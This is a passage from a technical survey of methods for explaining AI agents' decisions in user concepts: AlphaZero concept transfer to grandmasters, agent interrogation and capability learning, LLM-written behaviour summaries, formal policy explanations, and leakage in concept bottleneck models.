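The method has no step for collecting new concepts, but the same calculation could reveal a gap in the vocabulary. If ε is large even with the whole vocabulary, then two states have identical facts but the agent predicts very different results for them. An explainer could show the user those two states and ask what distinguishes them.

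### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Sometimes the user has no word for the difference. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible lines of play.

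They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move. They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's activations, and looked for directions that separated the line AlphaZero chose from the inferior lines it rejected:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations along the chosen and the rejected line. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the sizes of v's entries, keeps most of them at zero. (In practice the inequality needs a margin, since v = 0 satisfies it as written.) For concepts that a good line avoids, the inequality is reversed.

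They then applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that another program could learn. This student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. The researchers trained it on some of the concept's positions, tested it on others, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

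The researchers then filtered for novelty, keeping a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games reconstructed its direction better than patterns from grandmasters' games did. This second filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, and fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the teaching study. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

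| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and the paper gives a standard error of 0.12. But that mix of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.32 across the 13 concepts, so the result is less certain than the paper suggests.

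It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero positions would have tested this, but the study did not include one. The researchers did make this comparison for the student program, which learned more from the concept's own positions.

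One concept involves provoking a small weakness that matters only much later. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop so that the opponent advances a pawn, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn's new position makes a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. The researchers offer only rough descriptions of such concepts and warn that any label oversimplifies them.

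If these gains are real, people can learn to use a concept that has no name. But some of the world's best players needed a lot of time with worked examples to do so, far more than most users would spend on a single question.

### Symbols that a machine invents

Programs can also invent the facts of a planning model. Asai and Fukunaga's LatPlan (*Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, 2017) learns from unlabelled images of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. A neural network compresses each image into a list of true-or-false symbols from which it can rebuild the image. The system learns each action's preconditions and effects in terms of these symbols, gives the model to an ordinary planner, and turns the resulting plan back into pictures. Blai Bonet and Hector Geffner's 2019 method works from the graph of which states lead to which, without images.

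The argument for invented symbols is that they can capture whatever distinctions the task requires, including ones no user has thought of. They also don't depend on anyone's labels. LatPlan's plans are also easy to follow, because the user sees them as a series of images.

A person cannot follow LatPlan's reasons for a plan, because the symbols it learns need not mean anything to people. Sreedharan and Kambhampati therefore consider both methods unsuitable for explanation as they stand. The symbols may also be inconsistent. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (2021), a longer paper on LatPlan, had to make them more stable by adding to the training an assumption that each symbol is true only about 10% of the time.

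How often invented symbols match human ones probably depends on the agent and on which part of it one examines. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in the deeper layers accuracy fell to 50–65%.

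Sreedharan and Kambhampati suggest checking whether any invented symbol or combination of symbols corresponds to something the user already understands. After an alarm, an explainer could add the invented symbols to the list of candidates and run the precondition search again. It would then show the user pictures where the surviving symbol is true and pictures where it is false, and ask for a name. The user would have to name only one symbol instead of dozens. But each added symbol could survive by coincidence, so the search would need more samples.

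## Learning a full readable model by questioning the agent

When the system searches for a missing precondition, it answers one question and keeps only the precondition it finds. If the user asks about another foil, the system has to sample again, and if a foil fails in several places, the user learns only about the first failure. A complete symbolic model would solve both problems, because the explainer could check every step of any foil against it without querying the agent again.

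Pulkit Verma, Siddharth Srivastava and their colleagues at Arizona State University have developed several methods for learning such a model. The system gives the agent a series of small tests without needing a question from the user first. It chooses each test to rule out some of the models that are still possible.

### Agent interrogation

*Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) presents a method called agent interrogation. The method needs the user's predicates, each with a function that checks whether it is true in a simulator state. It also needs the names and parameters of the agent's actions, and a simulator in which the agent can carry them out.

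A query consists of a start state and a plan. The system runs the plan in the simulator, and the answer is the number of steps that worked and the state they led to. Suppose a delivery agent's truck t1 and package p1 are both at location l1, and the plan is to load the package into the truck twice. The answer is that one step worked and the truck is at l1 with the package inside. The agent doesn't need to know the user's vocabulary or have any description of its own actions.

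Testing every possible model this way would take far too long. A proposition can be positive, negative or absent in an action's precondition, and likewise in its effect, which gives nine combinations. Two of these are redundant, because an action can't make a proposition true if it already requires it to be true, or make it false if it already requires it to be false. That leaves seven, so two actions and five propositions allow 7^(2×5) models, or about 282 million.

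The method therefore settles one entry of the model at a time, where an entry is one predicate in either the precondition or the effect of one action:

1. Start with an empty model and pick an entry.
2. Make three candidate models, in which the predicate is positive, negative or absent at that entry.
3. Take two of the candidates and find a query for which they predict different answers.
4. Run the query and discard any candidate whose prediction was wrong.
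5. Once the entry is settled, move on to the next one.

Each rejection also removes every larger model that contains the rejected entry. In the example with 282 million models, suppose the system finds that the first action doesn't require the first proposition to be true. This rules out two of the seven combinations for that action and proposition, so the system can eliminate about 81 million models without listing them.

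### How a planner finds the right query

Step 3 uses an ordinary planner. The system gives it a joint problem in which every fact p has two copies, p₁ and p₂, one for each candidate. The planner may use an action a if at least one candidate allows it:

pre(a) = pre₁(a) ∨ pre₂(a)

If both candidates allow the action, each one's effects change its own copy of the facts. If only one allows it, a special fact d becomes true. The goal is

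d ∨ ∃p (p₁ ≠ p₂)

so the planner succeeds once the candidates disagree about whether an action is possible or what it does. The plan it finds becomes the query. Verma and colleagues prove that the joint problem has a solution exactly when some query can separate the two candidates. In their tests, no query needed a plan of more than three steps.

The paper's example of loading a truck shows what happens when a query fails. The table compares the real action with two candidates the system might be considering early on.

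| | What loading requires | What loading changes |
|---|---|---|
| Real action | Truck at l, package at l | Package in truck, package no longer at l |
| Candidate A | Truck at l | Package in truck |
| Candidate B | Truck at l | Nothing |

The system hasn't yet considered whether the package has to be at l. The planner therefore proposes a plan that loads p1, with a start state that puts the truck at l1 but doesn't mention the package. Candidate A predicts that the package will end up in the truck, and candidate B predicts that nothing will change. The action fails because the package isn't at l1. Both candidates predicted that it would work, so this answer can't distinguish between them.

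The system then searches its stored states for one that contains the same facts but in which the agent can load the package, and finds one where the package is also at l1. It changes individual facts and retries the action to see which ones the action depends on, and learns that the package must be at l1. When the agent tries loading again from a state with both the truck and the package at l1, the package ends up in the truck, which rules out candidate B. The package is also no longer at l1, so the system can reject any model in which loading leaves it there.

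Changing one fact at a time gives much stronger evidence than the random walks in Montezuma's Revenge. If an action works in one state and fails in another that differs only in one fact, the difference can't be a coincidence. However, this method needs a simulator that can set up a state from a list of facts. That is easy with trucks and packages, but in Montezuma's Revenge someone would have to know which bytes of the game's memory to change to remove the skull.

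### Results of the interrogation tests

Verma and colleagues tested the method on ten domains from the International Planning Competition, with the models hidden from the program. They also used two simulators, Sokoban and Doors, that return a picture of each state, and wrote an image classifier for each predicate. The program recovered the correct models. The table shows some of the query counts. A predicate counts once for each way of filling its slots with an action's parameters, and the number of entries is an upper limit.

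| Domain | Predicates | Actions | Entries (at most) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 30 | 17 |
| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 216 | 68 |
| Rovers | 82 | 9 | 1,476 | 370 |
| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 535 |
| Sokoban, from images | 35 | 3 | 210 | 201 |
| Doors, from images | 10 | 2 | 40 | 252 |

One answer can settle several entries, since an action that works in some state can't require any fact that is false there. This helps explain why the planning domains needed so few queries. The paper states that the number of queries never reached the number of entries, but Doors needed more than six times as many queries as entries. The paper gives no reason for the high number. Perhaps many of the plans failed and led to further tests.

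The researchers also ran FAMA, a program that learns action models from recorded behaviour, on randomly generated recordings. FAMA sometimes came close to the correct model sooner, but its accuracy kept rising and falling as it received more data. Its preconditions included facts that just happened to be true in the recordings, and FAMA had no way to test them.

A further theorem guarantees that the questioning ends and that the models it returns behave exactly like the agent's own. The theorem assumes that the task is deterministic, the predicates are exact, and the true model consists of simple lists of required and changed facts. In all of the tests, the hidden agent or simulator was built on such a model. The results therefore show that the method finds a readable model efficiently when one exists, but they do not show how often a learned agent's task has one.

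### From keystrokes to capabilities

A user may learn very little from even a correct model of an agent's actions. If the actions are five keystrokes, the model describes what each key does, but the user wants to know whether the agent can defeat a monster. The group's AAIR Lab therefore distinguishes an agent's functionality (its set of low-level actions) from its capabilities (what its planning and learning algorithms can achieve with those actions).

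Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, learn a list of capabilities without being told what they are. Their main example is a game based on The Legend of Zelda, in which the hero, Link, has to defeat the monster Ganon, collect a key and leave through a door. The method works as follows:

1. Give the agent random tasks, each with a start state and a goal state, and record the states it passes through.
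2. Describe each state in the user's predicates and remove consecutive repeats. When Link turns on the spot, for example, the game state changes but none of the user's facts do.
3. Treat each remaining change, from description s to description s′, as a possible capability. It makes the facts in s′ \ s true and the facts in s \ s′ false.
4. Replace specific objects with slots, and merge capabilities that now match.
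5. Use queries to complete the preconditions and effects.

One capability found this way applies when the player is next to a living monster, and it leaves the monster dead and its cell empty. A user would recognise this as defeating Ganon.

The queries come from the same planning procedure as in agent interrogation, but the system can't run a capability directly, because the keystrokes for defeating Ganon depend on where Link is standing and which way he is facing. The system instead converts the query into waypoints, which are game states for the agent to reach in order by its own methods. To find out whether this capability requires Ganon to be alive or dead, the system uses one state with Ganon next to Link and a second, otherwise identical state without Ganon. The agent gets from the first to the second, which rules out the model in which Ganon must already be dead.

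### What the capability theorems guarantee

The guarantees hold only if the task is deterministic, fully observable, and unchanging over time. The user's predicates must also be able to express a deterministic model of the capabilities. Finally, the task must be locally connected, meaning that some sequence of actions leads from any game state to any other with the same description. Link's facing direction meets this condition because he can always turn round. A limited supply of arrows wouldn't meet it if the user had no predicate for arrows, because Link couldn't get back the ones he had shot.

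Under these conditions, Verma and colleagues prove three main results:

- The learned model agrees with all the recorded behaviour. Adding any further precondition or effect would contradict something that an agent with the same recordings might do.
- Every capability is realisable. Whenever its preconditions hold, some sequence of the agent's low-level actions achieves its effects.
- As the number of recordings grows without limit, the probability of finding every capability that the predicates can express reaches 1. Each capability must have some chance of appearing in the recordings.

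The result about realisable capabilities guarantees that a suitable sequence of keystrokes exists in the game, but not that the agent would choose it. An exhaustive search would find the sequence, but a learned policy picks one action in each state and might never produce it. The guarantee is therefore weaker than a user would probably assume from reading "the agent can defeat the monster".

The experiments used four games and two kinds of agent, one following hand-written policies and the other using A\*, a standard search algorithm. None of the agents was a neural network. Larger grids required more queries for both kinds. The policy agents almost always needed more queries than the search agents because they often failed to follow the waypoints, but each of their queries took less time. The researchers measured only the number of queries and the time in these experiments, and relied on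 the theorems for the correctness of the descriptions. They also recruited 108 people for a study of how well people could use the descriptions.

### Capabilities with uncertain results

In *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023), the results of a capability can depend on chance. For example, a café robot can try to pick up an item if its arm is empty, its battery is charged, and it is where the item is. It ends up holding the item 70% of the time and loses its charge 20% of the time. In the remaining 10% of cases, nothing changes.

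Probabilities can take any value, so there are infinitely many possible models. The method, QACE, deals with this in two stages. It first learns the preconditions and the possible outcomes of each capability, trying every predicate as positive, negative or absent as before. It then estimates the probability of each outcome e of capability c by counting:

P(e | c) = (number of times e followed c) / (number of times c was executed)

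QACE queries the agent with a small policy instead of a fixed plan, because an unexpected outcome can make a plan's next step impossible. In one query, the robot picks up an item if its arm is empty, takes it to the dishwasher, and puts it inside. A planner for uncertain tasks builds a policy that is sure to reach a point where the two candidate models disagree. The query also sets a stopping condition, a maximum number of steps, and the number of attempts, which was five in the experiments. The system records every step of every attempt.

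Unlike capability discovery, QACE has to be given the names of the capabilities. The workshop paper *Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity* (Verma, Karia and colleagues, 2023) deals with this gap between discovering capabilities and modelling chance.

QACE's guarantees depend on the user's vocabulary. If the user has supplied only some of the predicates in the true model, everything QACE learns is still correct, but preconditions or effects may be missing. If the user has supplied exactly the right predicates, the first stage finds every precondition and effect. The estimated probabilities then converge to the true ones as the number of attempts grows, provided the outcomes are identifiable, meaning that there is a state from which one can tell them all apart. For example, if one outcome opens a door and another opens it and turns on a light, the system needs a state where the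 light is off to distinguish them.

Verma and his co-authors tested QACE on five simulated agents: the café robot, a warehouse robot, a driver, an emergency responder and a lift controller. They measured the distance between the learned model M and the true one T over a set D of test transitions:

δ(T, M) = (1/|D|) Σ |P_T(s′ | s, c) − P_M(s′ | s, c)|

where the sum covers every transition in D from state s to state s′ by capability c. The distance was close to zero for all five agents. QACE learned each model from a single problem with at most seven objects, and the test problems had twice as many. This works because the learned rules have slots for objects and don't refer to particular ones.

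They compared QACE with GLIB, which explores by choosing distant goals and having the agent try to reach them. One version of GLIB eventually stopped improving, and QACE needed at most 4% as many samples to reach the same accuracy. QACE was also faster for three of the four agents that both methods could handle. These tests also involved no learned policies, because four of the five agents came from planning benchmarks and the fifth, the café robot, used an existing planning system.

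### Reassessing an agent after it changes

Updating an agent's software or training it further can make a learned model of it out of date. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) gives the example of a rover that could collect rock samples with its battery at least half charged, but needs a full battery after an update. If mission planners still relied on the old model, the rover would collect too few samples.

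Their system, DAAISy, starts from the old model and a short recording of the agent's current behaviour. It works out which entries might have changed, marks them as unknown, and queries the agent only about those. New abilities are fairly easy to notice. If the rover collects a sample in a state that doesn't meet the old model's preconditions for doing so, at least one of those preconditions must be wrong.

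Lost abilities are harder to detect because a recording of successful behaviour doesn't include the actions that the agent can no longer perform. DAAISy therefore has the agent find the shortest plans it can, and compares these with the shortest plans in the old model. If the old model has the half-charged rover collect a sample straight away, but the real rover recharges first, the real plan is longer, so the rover must have lost some ability. The system then marks the old model's entries for the first action in the old plan that differs from the new one.

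The researchers tested this on six planning domains, using a recording of just ten steps for each. The table shows the number of queries DAAISy needed when half of the entries had changed, and the number agent interrogation needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch.

| Domain | Entries | Interrogation from scratch | DAAISy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 20 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 40 | 11.4 |
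| Termes | 134 | 115 | 27 |
| Rovers | 402 | 316 | 61 |

These savings can leave the model incomplete. Interrogation can continue until it finds the complete model, but DAAISy misses any change that leaves no sign in the recording. It learned nearly correct models for Gripper and Blocksworld when up to 40% of the entries had changed. When more than half had changed, accuracy was at least 70% in five of the six domains, and when all of them had changed, it was at least 50% in every domain. An explainer that used such a model could easily give a user a precondition that no longer applied.

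The test for lost abilities also depends on the agent planning optimally. A learned policy that takes an unnecessary detour would look as if it had lost an ability, and the system would query the agent about entries that hadn't changed.

### Foundation models as agents

The most recent work in this line, *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025), extends the approach to foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots, which people increasingly use to plan and act. The method creates test tasks with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of possible action sequences and runs more trials on the branches that look most useful. The test results rule out symbolic models that don't fit. The final model describes each capability, the conditions under which the system can execute it, and the probability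 of each outcome.

Bramblett and colleagues prove that the learned models are sound and complete and that they converge. They also report accurate results on several black-box systems, an important step beyond hand-coded policies and A\* search. But failures are harder to interpret with agents like these. A language model may fail a task because the task is impossible, because the model planned poorly, or because it misread the instructions. The learned probabilities would combine all three causes, and they might change with the wording of the tasks.

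### Full models compared with answers to single questions

The precondition search of Sreedharan and colleagues could sample up to 500 states for one question about Montezuma's Revenge, and their cost search could sample up to 750 for one question about Sokoban. Agent interrogation learned a complete model of another version of Sokoban with 201 queries. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because a query can contain several actions and the interrogator can choose its start states. Still, learning a full model probably takes less work overall if the user has more than a few questions, though most of the model would go unused if the user has only one question about a complicated task.

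A full model can also be used to find every problem with a foil, including those after the first failure. However, the models in this section don't include action costs. They could be used to explain that the player can't push while the switch is off, but not that pushing from a pink cell costs 10. Comparing costs would require either giving every action the same cost or adding a cost search like the one described earlier.

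A full model also requires a broader user vocabulary than the precondition search. On the first screen of Montezuma's Revenge, the precondition search can leave out the sword, but a model of the whole game has to include it. Agent interrogation uses simple lists of facts that can't contain an "or", so the user would have to supply "skull not on the left or has a sword" as a single predicate.

If the user hasn't named a relevant concept, the result of an interrogation can depend on how the simulator sets that concept in the states it builds. Suppose again that the player in Sokoban can push only while the switch is on, and that the user has named "in the right half" but not the switch. The system takes a state where pushing works and moves the player and the box to the left half. If the simulator leaves the switch on, pushing still works, and the system correctly drops "in the right half"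 as a precondition, but the learned model then has no precondition to explain why pushing sometimes fails. If the simulator builds the new state with the switch off, the push fails, and the system wrongly makes "in the right half" a precondition for pushing.

In a task that involves chance, the effect of a missing concept can look random. Suppose the café robot drops plates only when they are wet, and the user has no predicate for "wet". If 30% of the plates in the tests were wet, the learned model would give the robot a 70% chance of picking up any plate. That could be accurate on average, but the user wouldn't learn that drying the plates would solve the problem.

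Detector errors are more dangerous here than in the probabilistic version of the precondition search. Agent interrogation discards a candidate, and every model that contains it, after one wrong prediction. If each of the 201 Sokoban queries depended on one detector output, and the detectors were wrong 0.28% of the time, as in Montezuma's Revenge, the chance of at least one wrong answer would be 43%. Verma and colleagues leave noisy detectors to future work.

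Repeating queries would catch some of these problems, because two different answers from the same facts would be a warning sign, as lookalike states are in the precondition search. But the published program stores each answer and reuses it when the query recurs, so it would never detect the contradiction. It would have to rerun some queries, preferably from different simulator states that match the same facts.

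## Whether the explanation describes how the agent decides

The precondition search and agent interrogation both work by trying actions and recording what happens. A precondition learned this way describes the task as the agent's internal model represents it, but the agent may have avoided the user's foil for a different reason.

### A true precondition and a different reason

Suppose two agents have learned to play the first screen of Montezuma's Revenge. Agent A jumps when a skull is close by on the left. Agent B jumps whenever Joe reaches a certain spot on the lowest floor, because the skull was always next to that spot during training.

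| Situation on the lowest floor | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Joe at the usual spot, skull beside him | Jumps | Jumps |
| Joe at the usual spot, no skull | Walks left | Jumps |
| Joe somewhere else, skull beside him | Jumps | Walks into the skull |

In a normal game the two agents produce the same plan. If a user asks why Joe didn't walk left, the precondition search tries that action in sampled game states without running either policy. It therefore gives the same answer for both agents, that walking left requires "skull not on the left". This answer is true and matches agent A's reason, but it is unrelated to agent B's, and a user who expects agent B to avoid skulls elsewhere will be wrong.

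The method of Sreedharan and colleagues depends little on the agent, as their Sokoban experiments show. The researchers made the plans by playing the game themselves, so no learned policy chose the actions that the system explained. The explanations were still correct because they concerned the cost of pushing a box.

Sreedharan and his co-authors acknowledge this limit. Their method assumes that the agent reasons soundly with its internal model, which agent B fails to do when it walks into the skull. They write that such cases need a separate test of whether the agent conforms to the learned precondition or cost, because otherwise the explanation could give people undeserved trust in the agent. They reply that a preference account doesn't need the agent's reasons.

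An agent can pass a test of conformity without deciding for the reason the explanation gives. One could start the policy in states where the skull is on the left and count how often the agent walks left. The Montezuma experiments had 546 such states. If the agent never walked left in them, and the states were independent, one could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.55%. But an agent that always jumps on the lowest floor, with or without a skull, would also pass. One has to see what the agent does without the skull to find out whether the skull affects the decision.

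### Rules fitted to the agent's actions

Hayes and Shah's 2017 method makes this comparison, because its logical formulas describe when the policy picks a given action. For agent A, the formula for jumping would mention the skull. For agent B, it would mention Joe's position, as long as the user had named that position and some samples had the skull elsewhere.

Other researchers fit a readable copy to the whole policy. Saulières lists 34 such papers up to 2024, of which half used decision trees and only two used rules. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues learn rules from predicates that the user defines. Inductive logic programming searches for logical rules that account for a set of examples. Here each example is the facts that hold in a state and the action the agent took there. The program looks for the shortest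 set of rules that yields the agent's action in each example and no other action.

In one of their tests, two robots learn to carry requested shelves to a delivery point in a warehouse. Each robot can go forward, turn left, turn right, or load and unload a shelf, and it sees three cells in every direction. These are two of the ten rules for one robot, slightly rearranged:

```
forward :- ego(n), good_shelf(north, D), D <= 1.
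right   :- ego(g), goal(east, D), D >= 1.
```

Under the first rule, the robot goes forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. Under the second, it turns right if it is carrying a requested shelf and the delivery point is at least one cell to the east.

Veronese and colleagues propose several measures for such rules. The activation rate of an action a is

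α(a) = (times the agent took a and the rules yielded a) / (times the agent took a)

If a robot loaded a shelf 50 times and the rules yielded "load" in 40 of those states, the rate would be 80%. Feature coverage measures how much of the rules a predicate f takes up:

φ(f) = (conditions that use f) / (all conditions in the rules)

The ten rules for this robot use 24 predicates as conditions, not counting comparisons such as D <= 1. Ten of the 24 concern what the robot is carrying, which gives that predicate a coverage of 42%.

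The activation rate for the full set of rules rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. The paper defines this figure as the sum of the rates for the separate actions, so the rules accounted for less than a third of the robots' actions at best. The rules did much better on loading than on movement. Veronese and colleagues suggest this is because loading has one clear purpose, while a robot can replace one movement with others, such as a right turn with three left turns. The rates fell when they tested the rules on recordings from larger warehouses, but the rate for loading stayed fairly high.

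A high activation rate alone would not show that the rules are faithful, because it leaves out the states where the rules yield an action and the agent does something else. A rule that yielded "forward" in every state would have a rate of 100% for going forward. Some rules also look like coincidences, such as one that yields "forward" when the robot is carrying a requested shelf and the other robot is anywhere in view to the east.

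Feature coverage describes the rules rather than the network. It counts a rule that applies once as much as one that applies a thousand times, and the network may depend on something the user has no predicate for. The researchers also scrambled the values in the facts, for example changing "carrying a requested shelf" to "carrying another shelf". The activation rate fell most when they scrambled what the robot was carrying or where the requested shelves were, so the rules depend on these facts. But the robots never saw the scrambled versions. Finding out what the networks depend on would require changing the warehouse itself and letting the robots choose again.

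### Summaries written by language models

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) has a language model describe the agent in a paragraph, which most people would find easier to read than a list of rules. A program first turns every observation and action into text, for example that the agent is facing a locked door with a key to its left. The language model, GPT-4 Turbo in the tests, uses the text of many episodes to write several summaries of the agent's goals and habits. The system converts each summary into a numerical code for its meaning and keeps one whose distance from the average code is in the middle of the range.

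To check the language model's summaries, the researchers asked graduate students who had trained such agents to watch two minutes of video per agent and write their own summaries. They then split all the summaries into single claims and compared them, scoring 1 for a full match and 0.5 for a partial one. Over eight agents, the model's summaries covered 84% of the students' points on average, and the students supported 84% of the model's claims. All the students rejected the model's claim that one agent often checked for walls in its path and in adjacent cells.

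The experts saw only what the agents did, so their agreement can't confirm how the agents decided. The summary with the most support, at 93%, described an agent in the survival game Crafter that chose its actions at random. According to the summary, the agent had a poor survival strategy, tried to craft without understanding the prerequisites, and failed to learn from its mistakes. This may be a fair description of how the play looked, but it is wrong about how the agent decided, because the agent had no strategy and its actions didn't depend on the state of the game.

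Other summaries were more accurate. According to one, an agent's immediate surroundings heavily influenced its decisions, and the researchers had in fact restricted that agent's view to 3 by 3 cells. They could extend this into a proper test of faithfulness by building agents with known decision rules and checking whether the summaries identify those rules.

Readers can easily mistake fluent summaries for accounts of how the agent decides. In a study with 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the summaries to videos of an agent's most important moments, although the summaries did not make people significantly better at recognising the agent. One participant wrote that the agent sometimes seemed to turn corners at random and that the summary explained why.

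### Proofs about a neural network's choices

Rules and summaries based on recorded behaviour may be wrong about states that never came up. Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux (2023), in *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning*, avoid this problem by analysing the network itself. For them, an explanation is a set of facts z from the initial state that guarantees the agent's actions, whatever else is true:

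for every state s that contains z, πⁿ(s) = a₁, …, aₙ

where πⁿ(s) is the sequence of the first n actions that the policy picks when it starts from s. They look for a minimal explanation, from which no fact can be removed without losing the guarantee.

In their example, a traveller has to use a toll road and has neither cash nor a pass. The policy is to drive to a cash machine, withdraw money, drive to the toll gate and pay. One would expect the explanation to mention that the traveller has no cash and no pass. But suppose the policy withdraws cash only in sunny weather and otherwise buys a pass online. The explanation then has to include "it is sunny", because without that condition the actions could be different. A precondition search would never report the weather, since the cash machine also works in the rain. The formal explanation shows the user that the policy depends on the weather,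 which is odd.

The method finds a minimal explanation as follows:

1. Translate the network into a set of constraints that a mathematical solver can handle.
2. Start with all the facts in the initial state.
3. Remove one fact, and have the solver look for a state that contains the remaining facts but leads the network to a different action at some step.
4. If there is such a state, put the fact back. Otherwise leave it out. Then try the next fact.

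Selvey and colleagues prove that the solver can check a plan one step at a time, which avoids putting a copy of the network for every step into one set of constraints. After each action, the method uses the action's effects to update which facts are still known. The original facts explain the plan if and only if the known facts at every step guarantee the network's next action. A plan of n actions in a task with m state variables therefore needs at most about n × m calls to the solver.

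The researchers tested this on small problems, using networks designed for planning. They allowed three hours for each explanation, or four in Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms.

| Domain | Problems | Solved by the policy | Explained within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 2–10 blocks | 90 | 71% | All solved problems |
| Gripper, 1–15 balls | 15 | 100% | 93% |
| Sliding puzzle, 2 by 2 | 11 | 100% | All |
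| Parking, 2 cars | 22 | 55% | All solved problems |

Most of the Gripper explanations used a quarter of the available facts. For example, they left out which of the robot's grippers were free, because this followed from where the balls were. With 14 balls, the plan had 41 actions, and explaining it took 1,442 solver calls. Checking one step at a time was 5 to 10 times faster than checking the whole sequence at once.

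The networks were also unusually simple, trained so that many of their parts could be removed. The researchers wanted to test larger sliding puzzles, but they couldn't train simple networks to solve them, and standard networks were too large for the solver. They left ten problems out of the results because of numerical errors, so in practice the guarantee depends on the precision of the solver's arithmetic.

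The explanations hold for every state in the formal model, including states that could never occur. This can make them longer than necessary, because a fact may be needed only to rule out an impossible state. A decision may also have several minimal explanations. If a traveller has both cash and a pass, either one explains driving straight to the toll gate.

The method needs a readable planning model that updates the facts between steps and a network that takes those facts as input. A Montezuma agent that plays from game memory meets neither condition, so the same kind of proof for one of its decisions would produce a list of bytes.

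### Agents that have to decide through concepts

Instead of reconstructing an agent's reasons afterwards, one can build the agent so that it has to use the user's concepts. A concept bottleneck is a layer of a network that outputs the values of named concepts, and the rest of the network receives only those values. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes agents called SCoBots with several such layers in a row:

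images → objects → relations between objects → action

In the Atari agents of *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024), a readable set of rules makes the final choice, and another part learns to detect objects without labels. If one of the rules were to jump when a skull is on the left, the agent would actually use the skull detector's output to decide.

In return, the agent can't respond to anything its concepts leave out. How much reward it loses depends on the concepts. Ye and colleagues' agents lost almost none, while a badly chosen concept lowered the reward in Raman and colleagues' ring example. An agent could lose much more in a harder game with many relevant facts.

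An agent may also bypass the bottleneck. Concept detectors usually output a number between 0 and 1, which can carry more information than whether the concept is present. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) calls this leakage. Suppose a skull detector outputs 0.91 when the skull is moving towards Joe and 0.97 when it is moving away, and the agent jumps only when the output is 0.91. The user would read both numbers as "skull on the left" and would not learn that the agent's decision depended on the skull's direction.

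Rounding the outputs to 0 or 1 would remove the difference in this example. Some leakage still occurs with yes-or-no concepts, though it is weaker. One possible cause is that training changes when a detector fires. In Shindo and colleagues' Kangaroo agents, for instance, "left of the ladder" came to hold for ladders on other platforms.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that leakage also makes it harder to change a model's decisions by correcting its concepts. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones. The model's predictions should improve if it relies on what the concepts mean, but they may get worse if it relies on extra information in the predicted values, because the correction removes that information. One could test a game-playing agent the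 same way by giving it the true value of every concept and seeing whether its score falls.

Leakage can occur even when the detectors are accurate. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* reports leakage with detectors that represent their concepts faithfully, and it also reports unfaithful detectors without leakage, so leakage and unfaithfulness need separate tests. Ye and colleagues freeze their detectors before the final training of the policy, which stops that training from changing what the detectors respond to. The policy could still exploit small differences in the detectors' outputs.

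Some leakage may be worth keeping. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that a model with an incomplete set of concepts needs the extra information to predict well. It calls leakage benign if the values contain enough information to make up for the missing concepts and the part that represents each concept is separate from the rest, so that a person can still change it. This would let an agent perform well with a short vocabulary, but an explanation in the user's concepts would still omit whatever the agent took from the unnamed part. The user would therefore need to know how much that part mattered.

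This research on leakage concerns models that make single predictions, so it doesn't show how much information leaks in agents trained on reward.

### Changing the plan inside a Sokoban agent

An agent trained without a bottleneck may still represent facts that a person can name. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for such facts in an agent that plays Sokoban on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. The agent has no built-in model for predicting the results of its actions. Each of its network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square and updates them three times before each move.

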